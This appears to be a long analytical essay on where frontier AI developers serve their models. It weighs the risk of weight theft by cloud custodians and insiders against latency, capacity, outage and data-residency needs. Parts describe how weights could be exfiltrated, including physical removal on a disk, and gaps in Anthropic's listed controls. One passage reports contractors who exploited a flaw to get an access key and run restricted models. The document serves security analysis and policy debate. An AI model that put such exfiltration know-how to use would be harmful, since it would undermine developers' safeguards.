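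Karnofsky looked up how CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, defines an insider threat, and thought its definition fitted his own wider reading. He regarded people with authorized access as a natural group, since they are all hard to defend against and a company has its own reasons to keep their number small. One participant searched RAND's 2024 study and found that nearly every passage on insider threats mentioned only employees. (Habryka also put the question to Claude and Gemini, which agreed with him. That may say more about how the text reads than about what Anthropic meant.)

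The definition matters because it affects how many people Anthropic doesn't promise to stop. Habryka estimated that the wide reading exempted 2,000 to 3,000 people, where he and others had expected 50 to 100. Suppose each exempted person had a one in 100,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. A hundred people would then add 0.1% to the yearly risk, and 3,000 would add about 3%. The one in 100,000 figure is invented, but the thirtyfold difference comes from Habryka's headcounts, and it is a large difference to depend on how a footnote is read.

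Karnofsky replied that he didn't believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. Habryka agreed that almost nobody did, but said the footnote referred to access to *systems that process* the weights, which a data center manager can physically reach without being authorized to copy anything. Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had been thinking of people authorized to access the weights themselves, and that he had asked around and still didn't know why the policy was worded differently.

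This helped Habryka's case more than it hurt it. On Karnofsky's reading, a Google technician who can reach a server but isn't authorized to access the weights is not a sophisticated insider, so ASL-3 does cover that person. Karnofsky accepted this. He had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against such people, but said that the judgment wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. He guessed that it would be quite difficult for these technicians to get the weights out. Habryka thought it would be fairly easy for many of them with some help from their superiors.

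The argument began over whom the promise covered and ended in a factual disagreement about whether someone with authorized physical access and simple tools could get the weights out of a particular kind of server. A tester with permission to try could answer that, but none of the participants could answer it in public, and Habryka accepted that publishing details of a defense can help attackers.

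### How likely a theft by a cloud company is

Habryka thought it about 50% likely that at least one of the three companies had a corporate espionage team capable of this kind of work. He saw about a 6% chance that any of them would, within the next year, think it worth the risk to try to steal a competitor's weights in some such way. He thought the theft would be an enormous scandal if exposed, but one on that scale had happened before, when Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests.

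If the three companies are equally likely to try and decide independently, a combined chance of 6% means about 2% each. Not every attempt succeeds. If half did, *q* would be about 1%, and the total risk in the earlier example with forty sites and three custodians would be 11.4% a year instead of 14.1%, compared with 8.7% with no custodian risk. Even on Habryka's pessimistic view, custodians therefore add less risk than the 5% the example assumed for attacks that work at every site.

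These are one person's guesses, and they measure something slightly different from *q*. Habryka's 6% covers an attempt on any competitor, not only Anthropic, which makes it too high for this purpose. It also leaves out a corrupt technician acting alone and an outside hacker who gets in through the provider, which makes it too low. The year he was forecasting ended in November 2026. A successful theft might never become public, so the absence of a scandal would be weak evidence that no theft had occurred.

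Executives have good reasons not to steal the weights. All three companies make money by selling Claude, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A company caught stealing from one cloud customer would have to explain the theft to its other customers. The stolen model would also be hard to sell openly, because people could compare it with the original. The company could still study it privately for ideas about how to build its own models, or use it for research, and these uses become more valuable as the model becomes more capable. Karnofsky's doubts about motive excluded AI far beyond the level of late 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

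Lower-level staff at a supplier may break the rules without any strategic motive. In April 2026, rud.is reports, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an access key. They used it to run several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it, and they never reached any weights. They weren't data center staff, and sending a model questions is much easier than copying it, but the incident shows that workers at outside firms can get around the rules and go unnoticed for days.

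### What Anthropic has said since

Karnofsky said during the exchange that he would push for a clearer or revised text in the next version of the policy. He had also come to doubt that so much specific detail was a good idea. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the entire industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. Its own plan for weights is to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It has revised the policy several times since, and Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, from July, as current.

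The details of ASL-3 moved to the Risk Reports. In the February report, Anthropic said it had dropped the earlier lists of required controls as "overly rigid" but kept the aim of protecting the weights from most attackers. Corporate espionage is still in scope. Sophisticated insiders are still out of scope, and are still defined by their access to systems that process the weights. The definition doesn't mention a cloud company's employees. Habryka had asked for an explicit exception for the big providers, a different word, or at least a clear definition. As written, the text appears to leave a technician with standing access to the machines out of scope, though Karnofsky had said such a person was in scope.

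Anthropic was frank about the reason for the exclusions. It wrote that stopping sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". It also named ten of its controls. Several apply to its own staff and their equipment:

- a second employee has to approve access to the weights;
- only approved software runs on employees' devices;
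- staff log in with physical security keys, from devices that Anthropic manages;
- accounts with special privileges have to log in again every hour.

Other controls act on networks and storage. They divide the network into separate zones, limit how fast data can leave, reject sensitive commands from unapproved locations and stop anyone writing the weights to storage outside Anthropic's perimeter. The storage rule relies on policy tools that are built into the cloud and run by the cloud company. Central monitoring checks for unusual activity.

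These measures would help a great deal against a criminal with an engineer's stolen password, but much less against Habryka's espionage team, which doesn't need a login and could carry the weights out of the building on a disk. Anthropic includes physical attacks among the threats it plans for, but none of the ten controls is a guard, a lock, a camera or a seal on a server. In October 2024, it listed regular sweeps of its premises for intruders and listening devices among the safeguards it intended to have for ASL-3. It may well take such physical precautions and leave them off a list of notable controls. In a partner's building, the partner would normally have to take them.

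The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers stronger models, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. According to rud.is, the attackers in and out of scope are much the same as before, and Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of unknown flaws. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objects that this level of security is no longer good enough, because the theft of Model 2 would be "extremely bad".

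According to rud.is's paraphrase, Anthropic also gave three reasons to expect that weights will become harder to protect. New computing capacity is coming online at providers with uneven security, which gives attackers more targets. Models are improving faster than defenses. And as Anthropic makes its models harder to misuse or imitate through the normal service, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

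Anthropic's remark about uneven maturity comes close to conceding a point in the case for few custodians. It implies that some newer providers are less secure than the older ones, and that Anthropic is adding them anyway as it grows. One weak custodian can dominate the total risk, just as a weak site can. If Anthropic has two partners with a 1% risk each and adds a third with a 5% risk, the combined risk from partners rises from 2% to about 6.9%. Anthropic did not say which providers it had in mind, or whether they would hold its best models.

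In version 3 of the policy, Anthropic also recommends much stronger security across the industry once AI can greatly accelerate the work of top research teams. It thinks this would probably have to be roughly in line with RAND's SL4. If RAND's doubts about standard cloud service at that level still hold, a developer that followed the recommendation might have to remove its best models from its partners' ordinary data centers or persuade the partners to build different ones.

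Anthropic attaches a condition that bears on Habryka's case. Companies bound by a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Anthropic could then leave Google's executives off its list of likely thieves, because an outside body would be holding Google to the same rules. No such regime exists yet, and it would not address the risk of theft by a Google technician with debts or a foreign agent on Google's staff.

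### Developers that guard their own weights

Google's position with Gemini is simpler because it is both the developer and the cloud company. When it serves Gemini from its own data centers, no executive at an outside firm can order the theft of the weights, and Google can watch the cameras, check the logs and dismiss technicians itself.

Google's own *q* is still above zero. Its data centers have administrators, contractors and suppliers like anyone else's, and a flaw in its internal systems could expose every copy of Gemini at once. It also lacks a safeguard that a partnership can provide, which is a second company with its own reasons to notice that something is wrong. Google gives up part of its advantage when it installs Gemini on a customer's premises. The customer then controls physical access, as Google does for Claude, and Google has to rely on the machine's protections to keep the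 weights secret from the customer.

Anthropic is moving some way toward Google's arrangement. In October, Anthropic (2026) added targets for the physical security of data centers and for platform security to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. It said these matter more as it builds its own data centers and makes more use of "bare-metal" machines, which customers rent without the provider's usual management software. It hopes to achieve a strong majority of its planned security improvements, including these, by July 2027, and it plans to run some inference in isolated environments soon.

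A developer that stops using a cloud partner removes the partner's staff from the list of possible thieves, but it also loses the partner's experience. Amazon and Google have been guarding data centers for about twenty years, while a developer opening its first ones has to hire the guards, vet the technicians and inspect the deliveries itself. Suppose a developer moves ten sites from a partner, where each has a 0.1% yearly risk of theft, to new buildings of its own, where each has a 0.5% risk. The combined yearly risk from those sites rises from about 1% to about 4.9%, an increase larger than the 2% risk it would remove by dropping the partner as a custodian. The move reduces total risk only if the developer can soon run a building nearly as well as the partner does.

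## How much delay distance adds

When a developer closes its distant sites, some customers' requests have to travel further, regardless of who owns the buildings. The second premise of the case for few sites is that those customers will hardly notice the extra delay. The figures support this premise for most written work, but they support it less well for live speech and for AI agents that have to keep calling back to a user's own computer.

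### What makes up the wait

A question takes time to reach the server, and the reply takes time to come back. Together these make up the round-trip time. At the data center, the request may have to queue for a free replica. The model then reads the prompt and writes its answer. If the service streams the answer, showing each token as soon as it is ready, the last token appears after

$$T = R + Q + P + \frac{N}{s},$$

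where *R* is the round-trip time, *Q* the time in the queue, *P* the time spent reading the prompt, *N* the number of tokens in the answer and *s* the number the model generates per second. The wait for the first token is roughly the first three terms. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open models, starts that clock when the customer submits the request, and measures generation speed separately from the first token onward.

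Distance adds delay only through *R*, which counts once per streamed answer. The server sends each token without waiting for the user's machine to acknowledge the previous one, so distance delays every token by the same amount. Opening a new encrypted connection usually takes two more round trips, one to make contact and one to agree on keys, but an app can then keep the connection open.

### The physical floor and real routes

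Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. For a server 10,000 kilometers away, the round trip therefore takes at least

$$R_{\min} = \frac{2 \times 10{,}000\ \text{km}}{200{,}000\ \text{km/s}} = 0.1\ \text{s} = 100\ \text{milliseconds}.$$

No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometers apart along the surface, so the floor never exceeds 200 milliseconds. Real routes take longer because cables bend around coastlines and equipment along the way adds delay. New York and London are about 5,600 kilometers apart, which gives a floor of 56 milliseconds, while Verizon's *IP Latency Statistics* lists an average of 70 milliseconds for its transatlantic route in October 2026. The averages that month were 112 milliseconds across the Pacific, 152 between Australia and the United States, 169 between Singapore and the United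 States, and 204 between North America and India.

These are times between major network hubs, so a customer's own connection adds further delay. Routes can also get slower without warning. Verizon's average between Singapore and Sydney rose from 93 milliseconds in August to 176 in October, which would have slowed responses for Australian users served from Singapore.

Microsoft publishes median round-trip times between its cloud regions. Its figures for June 2025 can be used to compare serving everyone from Virginia with serving each user from the nearest of three sites, in Virginia, the Netherlands and the Tokyo area.

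| Users near | Round trip to Virginia (milliseconds) | Round trip to the nearest of the three sites (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| São Paulo | 119 | 119 |
| Dubai | 185 | 122 |
| Sydney | 201 | 104 |
| Johannesburg | 219 | 164 |
| Singapore | 223 | 73 |
| Pune, India | 241 | 127 |

If forty sites brought all of these down to about 20 milliseconds, using three sites instead would add between 50 and 145 milliseconds per round trip for these users. The added delay would be much smaller for users in Europe, Japan and the eastern United States. A round trip of 150 milliseconds, the figure used in the cases below, is therefore close to the longest that users would face with three well-placed sites.

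### How long the model takes

The most capable models usually take seconds to start answering because they write out hidden reasoning first. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the wait for the first token of the answer from OpenAI's model as 3.07 seconds at low effort, 5.91 at medium, the default, and 200 at maximum. For Anthropic's models, its *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 2.27 seconds at low effort, and its *Claude Opus 5* lists 2.76 to 22.92 seconds, depending on effort. The listed speeds are 45 to 49 tokens a second for GPT-6 Astra, about 62 for Fable 5.1 and 72 to 78 for Opus 5. Newer versions now lead Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, but the waits would have to be far shorter for an ocean crossing to make up most of them.

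Simpler models answer sooner. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) measured how long text took to appear on a user's screen, using GPT-5.1 and a fast DeepSeek model. With streaming, the median waits ranged from 0.55 to 2.04 seconds. An extra 150 milliseconds would lengthen the shortest median wait by about a quarter.

Long prompts add to the wait. The research organization Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning switched off, took 1.32 seconds to produce its first token after a prompt of about 50,000 tokens and 17.43 seconds after one of about 850,000. For the four slightly older OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested, adding 10,000 tokens to a 100,000-token prompt lengthened the wait by 0.07 to 0.22 seconds. Sending a request across the Pacific therefore delays the answer about as much as adding another long report to the prompt.

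Queueing delay is less predictable than network delay, and it can be longer than the delay from crossing an ocean. For *WANSpec*, Martin and Dogar (2026) collected more than 900,000 timings of Claude 3 Haiku, a small and by now old model, by sending very short prompts between Amazon's cloud regions. The median wait was shortest when a request stayed in its own region. But for requests from London, Virginia and Oregon, the 95th-percentile wait (which only the slowest 5% exceed) was shortest when the request went to another continent. Network delays stayed steady, so Martin and Dogar attribute the longest waits to queues in the busy regions, although they couldn't see inside Amazon's system.

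*What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) reports even wider variation in response times over five days of tests on several providers. The slowest response took up to 69 times as long as the fastest for the same question and answer length. Paying OpenAI for priority processing reduced both the delay and the variation. A customer who wants faster answers may gain more from priority processing than from a closer data center.

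Concentration could even shorten the queues, because busy hours fall at different times around the world. In *SkyLB*, Xia, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined a sample of chat traffic from five regions. Over the day, load varied by a factor of 2.9 to 33 within individual regions, but by only 1.3 when the regions were combined. Buying enough machines for the combined peak cost 40.5% less than buying for each region's own peak. A developer could spend part of that saving on spare replicas. A provider with many sites can also pool load by forwarding requests among them, but then some requests still travel far.

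The nearest replica may also be the wrong choice for a long conversation, because another replica may still have the earlier messages in memory and can continue without rereading them. *GORGO* (Toniolo, Thorstenson and Dinesh, 2026) describes a router that takes distance, queues and rereading into account together. The router cut the 95th-percentile wait for the first token by 7 to 16% compared with simpler rules.

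### A written answer

A model that writes 100 tokens a second takes 5 seconds to write a 500-token answer, and a 150-millisecond round trip adds 3% to that. This overstates the share added by distance, because it leaves out the wait before the first token. With GPT-6 Astra's default wait of 5.91 seconds and speed of 46 tokens a second, an answer of the same length takes nearly 17 seconds, and the round trip is less than 1% of that time.

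Distance adds a larger percentage to the response time when a model generates text faster. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Opus 5 which, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, runs at about 2.5 times the standard 52.8 tokens a second. A 500-token answer would then take 3.8 seconds to generate, and the 150 milliseconds added by distance would lengthen that by 4%. At 1,000 tokens a second, the same 150 milliseconds would add 30%, but the full answer would still arrive in about two-thirds of a second.

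Other changes to the service reduce delay more than moving it closer to users. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes serving large open models from data centers near users, which is a selling point for the company. Compressing the weights of one of these models, GLM 5.2, raised its speed for a single request from 60 to 92 tokens a second. This saves 2.9 seconds on a 500-token answer, nearly twenty times what a user would save by avoiding a 150-millisecond round trip.

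Even much longer detours may be tolerable. *PlanetServe* (2025) tested a system that protects users' privacy by passing requests through a chain of relays. With the relays spread over four continents, the detour took about 0.92 seconds, which the paper calls modest compared with the time the model needs. That description is fair for a long answer but less so for a quick one, and the paper acknowledges that users of interactive services may notice the delay.

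### An agent that calls back to the user's machine

An AI agent works in steps, such as opening a file, editing it, and running a test. If the model is in Virginia and the files are on a laptop in Sydney, each request has to cross the Pacific and its result has to return before the model can start the next step. At 150 milliseconds per round trip, 200 sequential calls add 30 seconds of delay.

How much that matters depends on how long the rest of the job takes. If the model needs 2.27 seconds before each step, as Fable 5.1 does at low effort, 200 steps take at least seven and a half minutes, and the lost half-minute adds about 7%. Someone watching the agent work might mind the extra wait, but a user who is doing something else won't. The percentage will grow if models get much faster at each step.

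The developer can remove nearly all of this delay by moving the tools instead of the model. It gives the agent a workspace in or near the data center, with a copy of the user's files, a command line and a browser. If each call then spends a millisecond on the network, 200 calls add only 0.2 seconds of delay. The instructions and the finished work each cross the ocean once.

The workspace runs code that outsiders chose, so a cautious developer wouldn't want it inside the perimeter that protects the weights. It can have its own site without adding much delay, because light makes the round trip to a building 50 kilometers away in half a millisecond.

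Some tools can't be moved, such as a laboratory instrument, the screen of the user's own computer, or a database that a company won't copy. The agent can still group its calls. If it requests ten files at a time instead of one after another, 200 calls take 20 round trips and add 3 seconds of delay. Grouping works only when the calls in a group don't depend on each other's results.

### Voice, robots and code completion

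People in conversation usually leave gaps of about 200 milliseconds between speakers. A 150-millisecond round trip uses three-quarters of that, leaving about 50 milliseconds for the model to respond. Zhang and McDonald, in *How OpenAI delivers low-latency voice AI at scale*, list a low and stable round-trip time among their requirements because users immediately hear network problems as awkward pauses and clipped interruptions. When a user cuts in, a distant model keeps generating speech until the interruption reaches it. An app can hide some of this delay by stopping playback as soon as the microphone picks up speech.

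Distance matters more as voice models respond faster. The engineer Luke Curley, in a reply to OpenAI that Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, objected that language models aren't particularly responsive anyway. He was complaining about software that discards late audio when it could wait for the sender to repeat it, but his remark also applies to delay from distance. If a model takes 600 milliseconds to start speaking, a 150-millisecond round trip stretches the gap to 750, and both are far longer than people are used to. If it takes only 100, the same round trip turns a natural pause into a slightly slow one of 250. With the three sites in the table, distance would add 73 milliseconds for a caller in Singapore and 164 for one in Johannesburg.

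If a robot had to wait for a distant model before every movement, a 150-millisecond round trip would limit it to at most six or seven corrections a second. A hand moving at one meter a second would travel 15 centimeters between corrections. Balance and grip therefore need a controller on the robot itself, but the distant model can still make slower decisions, such as which object to pick up next.

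Code completion, where a suggestion appears as a programmer types, leaves almost as little room for delay. A 20-token suggestion at 100 tokens a second takes 0.2 seconds to generate, and distance adds 75% to that time. A quick typist presses a key about every 0.2 seconds, so the suggestion may no longer fit when it arrives. But small, fast models suit the task, so an AI developer can serve it locally without sending its best weights abroad.

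### Whether inference has to be near users

Brookings writes that inference is "latency-sensitive" and that siting it near users can improve performance and lower bandwidth costs, but it gives no figures. Baseten's *Multi-Cloud Capacity Management*, a guide from a company that sells inference, advises running models "as close to end users as possible". Its rule of thumb is 5 milliseconds per time zone, or 15 milliseconds one way from New York to San Francisco. That underestimates the delay, since light in fiber would need about 21 milliseconds for the same trip, and Microsoft's median for the round trip between Virginia and California is 74. Even so, the actual delay is a small part of a wait of several seconds.

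Having servers close to users matters more for ordinary websites than for language models. Xia and colleagues point out that a web page or search query often takes only tens of milliseconds to process, while a request can spend up to 200 milliseconds traveling between regions. Language models often take seconds or tens of seconds, so travel is a smaller share of the total delay. Akamai sells computing close to users and so has an incentive to stress distance, but it reports a similar view from an industry panel, which held that large-scale inference is only moderately sensitive to distance and that the edge of the network is for real-time decisions.

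Brookings' claim holds for natural voice conversation, code completion, robots that need the model to react quickly and, to a lesser degree, agents that depend on tools that can't move. It is weak for written chat, questions about long documents, hard problems that take minutes of reasoning, and agents whose tools can sit near the model. A user who waits 200 seconds for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort won't notice whether the model is nearby. This supports the case for few sites, because the hardest work, for which customers most need the best model, tends to be affected least by distance.

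The saving on bandwidth is also small for text, though it would be larger for video. A 500-token answer is about 2 kilobytes, and even if the streaming format makes it fifty times larger, it is only about 100 kilobytes.

Amazon's customers have already had to accept some distance. Martin and Dogar counted 30 regions where Amazon offered its Bedrock service, but only three of them offered Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model when Anthropic released it. Smaller models were available much more widely.

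### What can go near users without the weights

A provider can shorten the wait by putting parts of its network close to customers. The most useful part is a connection endpoint, a server that accepts the customer's connection and passes requests on to the distant model. Suppose a round trip takes 150 milliseconds to the model and 10 to the endpoint. Without the endpoint, a first request takes about 450 milliseconds of network time, because opening the connection takes two round trips to the model and the request takes a third. With the endpoint, the first two trips take 20 milliseconds in total, and the request takes about 150 because the endpoint already has a connection open to the model's site. This reduces the total to about 170 milliseconds, though later requests gain much less.

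Large providers already work this way. Microsoft says customers enter Azure's network through edge locations around the world. InfoQ's *OpenAI Outlines WebRTC Architecture for Low-Latency Voice AI at Scale* (2026) reports that OpenAI's voice service keeps lightweight relays close to users while separate machines manage each call. The relays can get audio off the public internet sooner, which should mean fewer lost or late packets, but they don't bring the model closer. Xia and colleagues put a load balancer, the program that chooses a replica, in every region. With a single central load balancer, a request might cross the world to reach it and then cross again to reach the replica.

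Caches help with anything that stays the same between users, such as the app's pages and images. They can also store finished answers, but few people ask exactly the same question in the same context, and a cached answer to a slightly different question may be wrong. The memory that saves the model from rereading an ongoing conversation is useful only on machines that run the model, so it has to stay with the weights. For these reasons, *Smaller, Smarter, Closer* (2025) concludes that content delivery networks, which keep copies of web content near users, can reduce the delay but not remove it while the processing stays remote.

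A thief who broke into an endpoint would find no weights. The thief might still read customers' conversations if the endpoint decrypts traffic, and might look for a way through the network into the serving site, so endpoints need guarding. Endpoints also don't shorten the distance a prompt has to travel, and some countries restrict where their residents' data may go.

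## Capacity, data residency and government policy

Anthropic rents machines from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and more than a dozen smaller companies. Power and chips are scarce, data centers sometimes fail, and some customers and governments require data to stay in a particular country. Speed explains little of this spread, since most customers would hardly notice the delay from a more distant server. The third premise of the case for few sites is that a developer can handle all these constraints from a handful of places. It may be able to handle scarcity and outages that way, but it can't satisfy strict rules about where a company processes data.

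### How many large sites would be enough

Developers usually state their computing capacity as the electricity it can draw. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The range is wide, from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts, because the figure comes from a memo in which OpenAI estimated its competitor's capacity. A newsletter post, *AI* (Parekh, 2026), relays a projection of 5 gigawatts for 2026 and more than 15 for 2028.

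The largest site in November 2026 was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computers can draw 1.04 gigawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 follows at 0.95 gigawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 0.82. The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2.26 gigawatts in 2028.

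Only part of a developer's capacity answers customers' requests. According to Parekh, Anthropic expected to spend more than twice as much on training in 2026 as on inference, which leaves inference less than a third of the two combined. If the machines divide the same way as the money, Anthropic's serving in 2026 needs at most about

$$\frac{5\ \text{GW} \times \frac{1}{3}}{1.04\ \text{GW}} \approx 1.6$$

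sites the size of New Carlisle. The table repeats the calculation for other years, and for a larger share of serving.

| End of year | Anthropic's capacity (GW) | A very large site at the time (GW) | Sites needed if serving takes a third | Sites needed if serving takes half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2026 (projected) | 5 | 1.04 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 2028 (projected) | 15 | 2.26 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

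So two or three very large sites could handle all of Anthropic's serving today, and three or four of the largest planned ones could do it in 2028. These numbers are rough, because Epoch AI expects only about 80% of its estimates for individual sites to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and nobody knows how much of Anthropic's capacity will go to serving in 2028. Serving only the most capable model would take less capacity, since cheaper models handle some of the requests.

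The number of sites required has been rising even though the sites are growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but Anthropic is growing faster than that.

Epoch AI estimates that Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Even at Anthropic's end-of-year capacity, that share is about 140 megawatts, which one mid-sized campus could supply. So if the three companies do need to load Claude in dozens of regions, a shortage of power can't be the reason.

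### Why developers rent wherever they can

Anthropic can't add another site like New Carlisle within a month. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company told investors that customers want more computing than it has, and that it has underestimated its needs before. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and fills the gaps with short-term rentals. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the company's loss in the third quarter of 2026 to these rentals. Because Anthropic spent $5 billion on machines at short notice, it probably took whatever was available and had little time to inspect the buildings.

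Delaying serving until a secure site is ready is expensive. According to Parekh, a Louisiana campus that will supply Anthropic with 245 megawatts of computing from 2027 could bring in $1.3 billion a month if all of it went to inference, against about $200 million a month to lease the chips. At that margin, delaying a gigawatt of serving by one month would cost about $4.5 billion.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives a much smaller number. In its financial model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt data center in the United States about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. The model counts rent for the machines instead of sales of answers, and it treats most of the revenue as postponed rather than lost. Even so, the delay costs more than a doubling of the price of electricity would.

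Developers therefore take on small sites that already have power. Parekh lists several former bitcoin miners among Anthropic's suppliers, which have grid connections at places such as old aluminum smelters and failed hydrogen plants. Forkast describes a six-year, $10 billion deal for 133 megawatts in Norway. With sites of that size, Anthropic would need 13 instead of two to serve its models in 2026.

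Small sites can also get power sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that on-site gas turbines, which let a data center start up without waiting for the grid, work well for hundreds of megawatts but are difficult to use at gigawatt scale. Grid operators may also connect a data center earlier if its owner agrees to cut demand for a few peak hours a year. A developer can move the work to its other sites during those hours, but it needs more machines in reserve if it has three sites than if it has forty.

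A developer does not have to load its best model at every site it rents. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic spent years building to assign work to different chips at different providers. The company could use it to keep its most capable model at the largest and best-guarded sites, and run research experiments and cheaper models at the smelters.

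The main obstacle is that training needs the largest sites too. A big training run works best with its chips close together, while serving can be split into as many pieces as there are replicas, so a developer that cares only about output will train at New Carlisle and serve from whatever is left. Putting both at the same few campuses would slow research somewhat. It would also avoid new locations for the weights, because a site that trains a model already holds them. (The drawback is that serving connects the site to the outside world, and a training center can do with much less of that.)

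Scarcity makes it harder to cut the number of custodians than the number of sites. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD, and a developer that needs all of them has to deal with several companies. Anthropic announced that its agreement with Amazon alone covers up to 5 gigawatts for training and serving, with nearly 1 gigawatt coming online by the end of 2026. It was already using more than a million of Amazon's chips, which would draw about 0.9 gigawatts at Epoch AI's estimate of 871 watts per chip. Together, the existing chips and the capacity due by the end of 2026 would just cover the 1.7 gigawatts of serving calculated above but leave almost nothing for training, so Anthropic would still need other suppliers.

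Anthropic also has a commercial reason to avoid depending on one supplier. It has warned investors, Forlini notes, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and might put their own needs first. In response, it leases chips through a program called Anthropic Direct and has partners run them in dedicated buildings. This frees it from depending on its competitors, but it also has to trust the partners.

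### Spare machines for outages

If a developer serves the world from one building and the power fails, everyone loses the service. With several sites, the others can take over, provided they have enough spare machines. Suppose customers need capacity *D* and the developer has *n* equal sites, any one of which may fail. The remaining *n* − 1 must carry everything, so each needs *D*/(*n* − 1), and the total is

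$$\text{total capacity} = \frac{n}{n-1}\,D, \qquad \text{spare share of the total} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

Half of all the machines are spare with two sites, a third with three, and only 2.5% with forty. For the 1.7 gigawatts of serving in the example, three sites need 2.5 gigawatts in total and forty need 1.71. Parekh puts the cost of building AI data centers at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, so the extra reserve of about 0.8 gigawatts would cost about $40 billion if left idle.

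Spare capacity can be used for research until it is needed for serving. Anthropic uses more machines for research and training than for serving, and it can interrupt research and training. If it had three sites the size of New Carlisle, each would normally use 0.56 gigawatts for serving and have 0.48 left for research. If one site failed, Anthropic would switch 0.28 gigawatts at each of the other two from research to serving. Training runs can resume from their last saved state, so Anthropic would lose some hours of research but wouldn't lose customers.

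This only works on machines the developer controls. Epoch AI points out that when a cloud company sells a developer's models, the developer may be unable to switch the machines running them to research. The cloud company would need its own reserve of machines, or would have to borrow them from other customers.

Adding sites beyond three gives little extra protection if outages are independent. If each of three sites is down 0.1% of the time, about nine hours a year, two of them will be down together for less than two minutes a year. In practice, however, the outages that matter most affect several sites at once.

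In October 2025, a fault in the software that manages network addresses for one of Amazon's databases disrupted Amazon's Northern Virginia cloud region for most of a day. An operator using three of Amazon's many buildings there would have needed a site in another region to avoid the disruption. In June 2025, Google sent out a faulty change to the system that checks customers' requests, which disrupted its cloud around the world within minutes. An operator using forty Google regions would have been no safer than one using three, because every region received the change.

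War can also damage several sites at once. Brookings reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. The strikes interrupted the power supply, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Two of the data centers were in the United Arab Emirates and one was in Bahrain, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

These cases support using a few sites that are far apart and don't all install new software on the same day. Phillips-Robins and colleagues correctly argue that a network of facilities is more resilient than any single one, and three sites on two continents are enough to form a network.

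### Storing data in a country and processing it there

Suppose a hospital in Munich requires its AI provider to keep patients' data in Germany. The provider can store the conversation history in Germany, send each question to a model in Virginia, and delete everything there once the answer has been sent. This complies with a rule that the data be stored in Germany, but breaks a rule that it be processed there, because the model runs in Virginia.

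Only the stricter rule, which covers processing as well as storage, requires moving the weights. Old conversations can be stored without a model nearby, but a machine answering a question needs the question and the weights unencrypted in the same place. If the question may not leave Germany, the weights have to go there. Methods exist for computing on encrypted data, but they are far too slow for a frontier model.

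Some strict-sounding laws restrict only storage. India's central bank requires companies to store payment data only in India, but lets them process a payment abroad if they bring the data back and delete the foreign copy within a day. Under a rule like that, companies could use an AI model hosted only outside India.

EU law doesn't generally require companies to store or process personal data locally either. The General Data Protection Regulation, the main privacy law, lets them send it to countries whose protections the European Commission has approved, and elsewhere under approved contract terms. Since 2023, the Commission's approval has covered American companies that join a special privacy framework. A developer in that framework can lawfully process a French customer's question in Virginia.

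That permission could disappear, because the EU's highest court struck down the framework's two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020, although the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the current framework in September 2025. If the highest court struck down this one too, developers might have to process European data in Europe. One European site could then serve all 27 member states, because the regulation lets data move freely among them.

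Customers often ask for more than the law does, especially banks, hospitals and government agencies, and they write it into their contracts. The developers' offers reflect the difference between storage and processing:

- In November 2025, OpenAI let business customers choose among ten countries and regions for stored data. It had been processing some requests within Europe since February, but for most of the ten it promised only storage.
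- In February 2026, Anthropic began letting customers of its direct service require processing in the United States, for 10% more. The alternative was processing anywhere.
- Amazon and Google also charge about 10% more for regional endpoints on newer Claude models.

In November 2025 Microsoft announced that by the end of 2026 it would process requests to its Copilot assistant within the customer's own country in 15 countries, starting with Australia, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. Copilot relied mainly on OpenAI's models, and keeping the promise requires a copy of each model it covers in all 15 countries. Microsoft initially excluded Anthropic's models from the promise when it added them to Copilot, so a company can evidently sell a model worldwide without promising to process requests locally.

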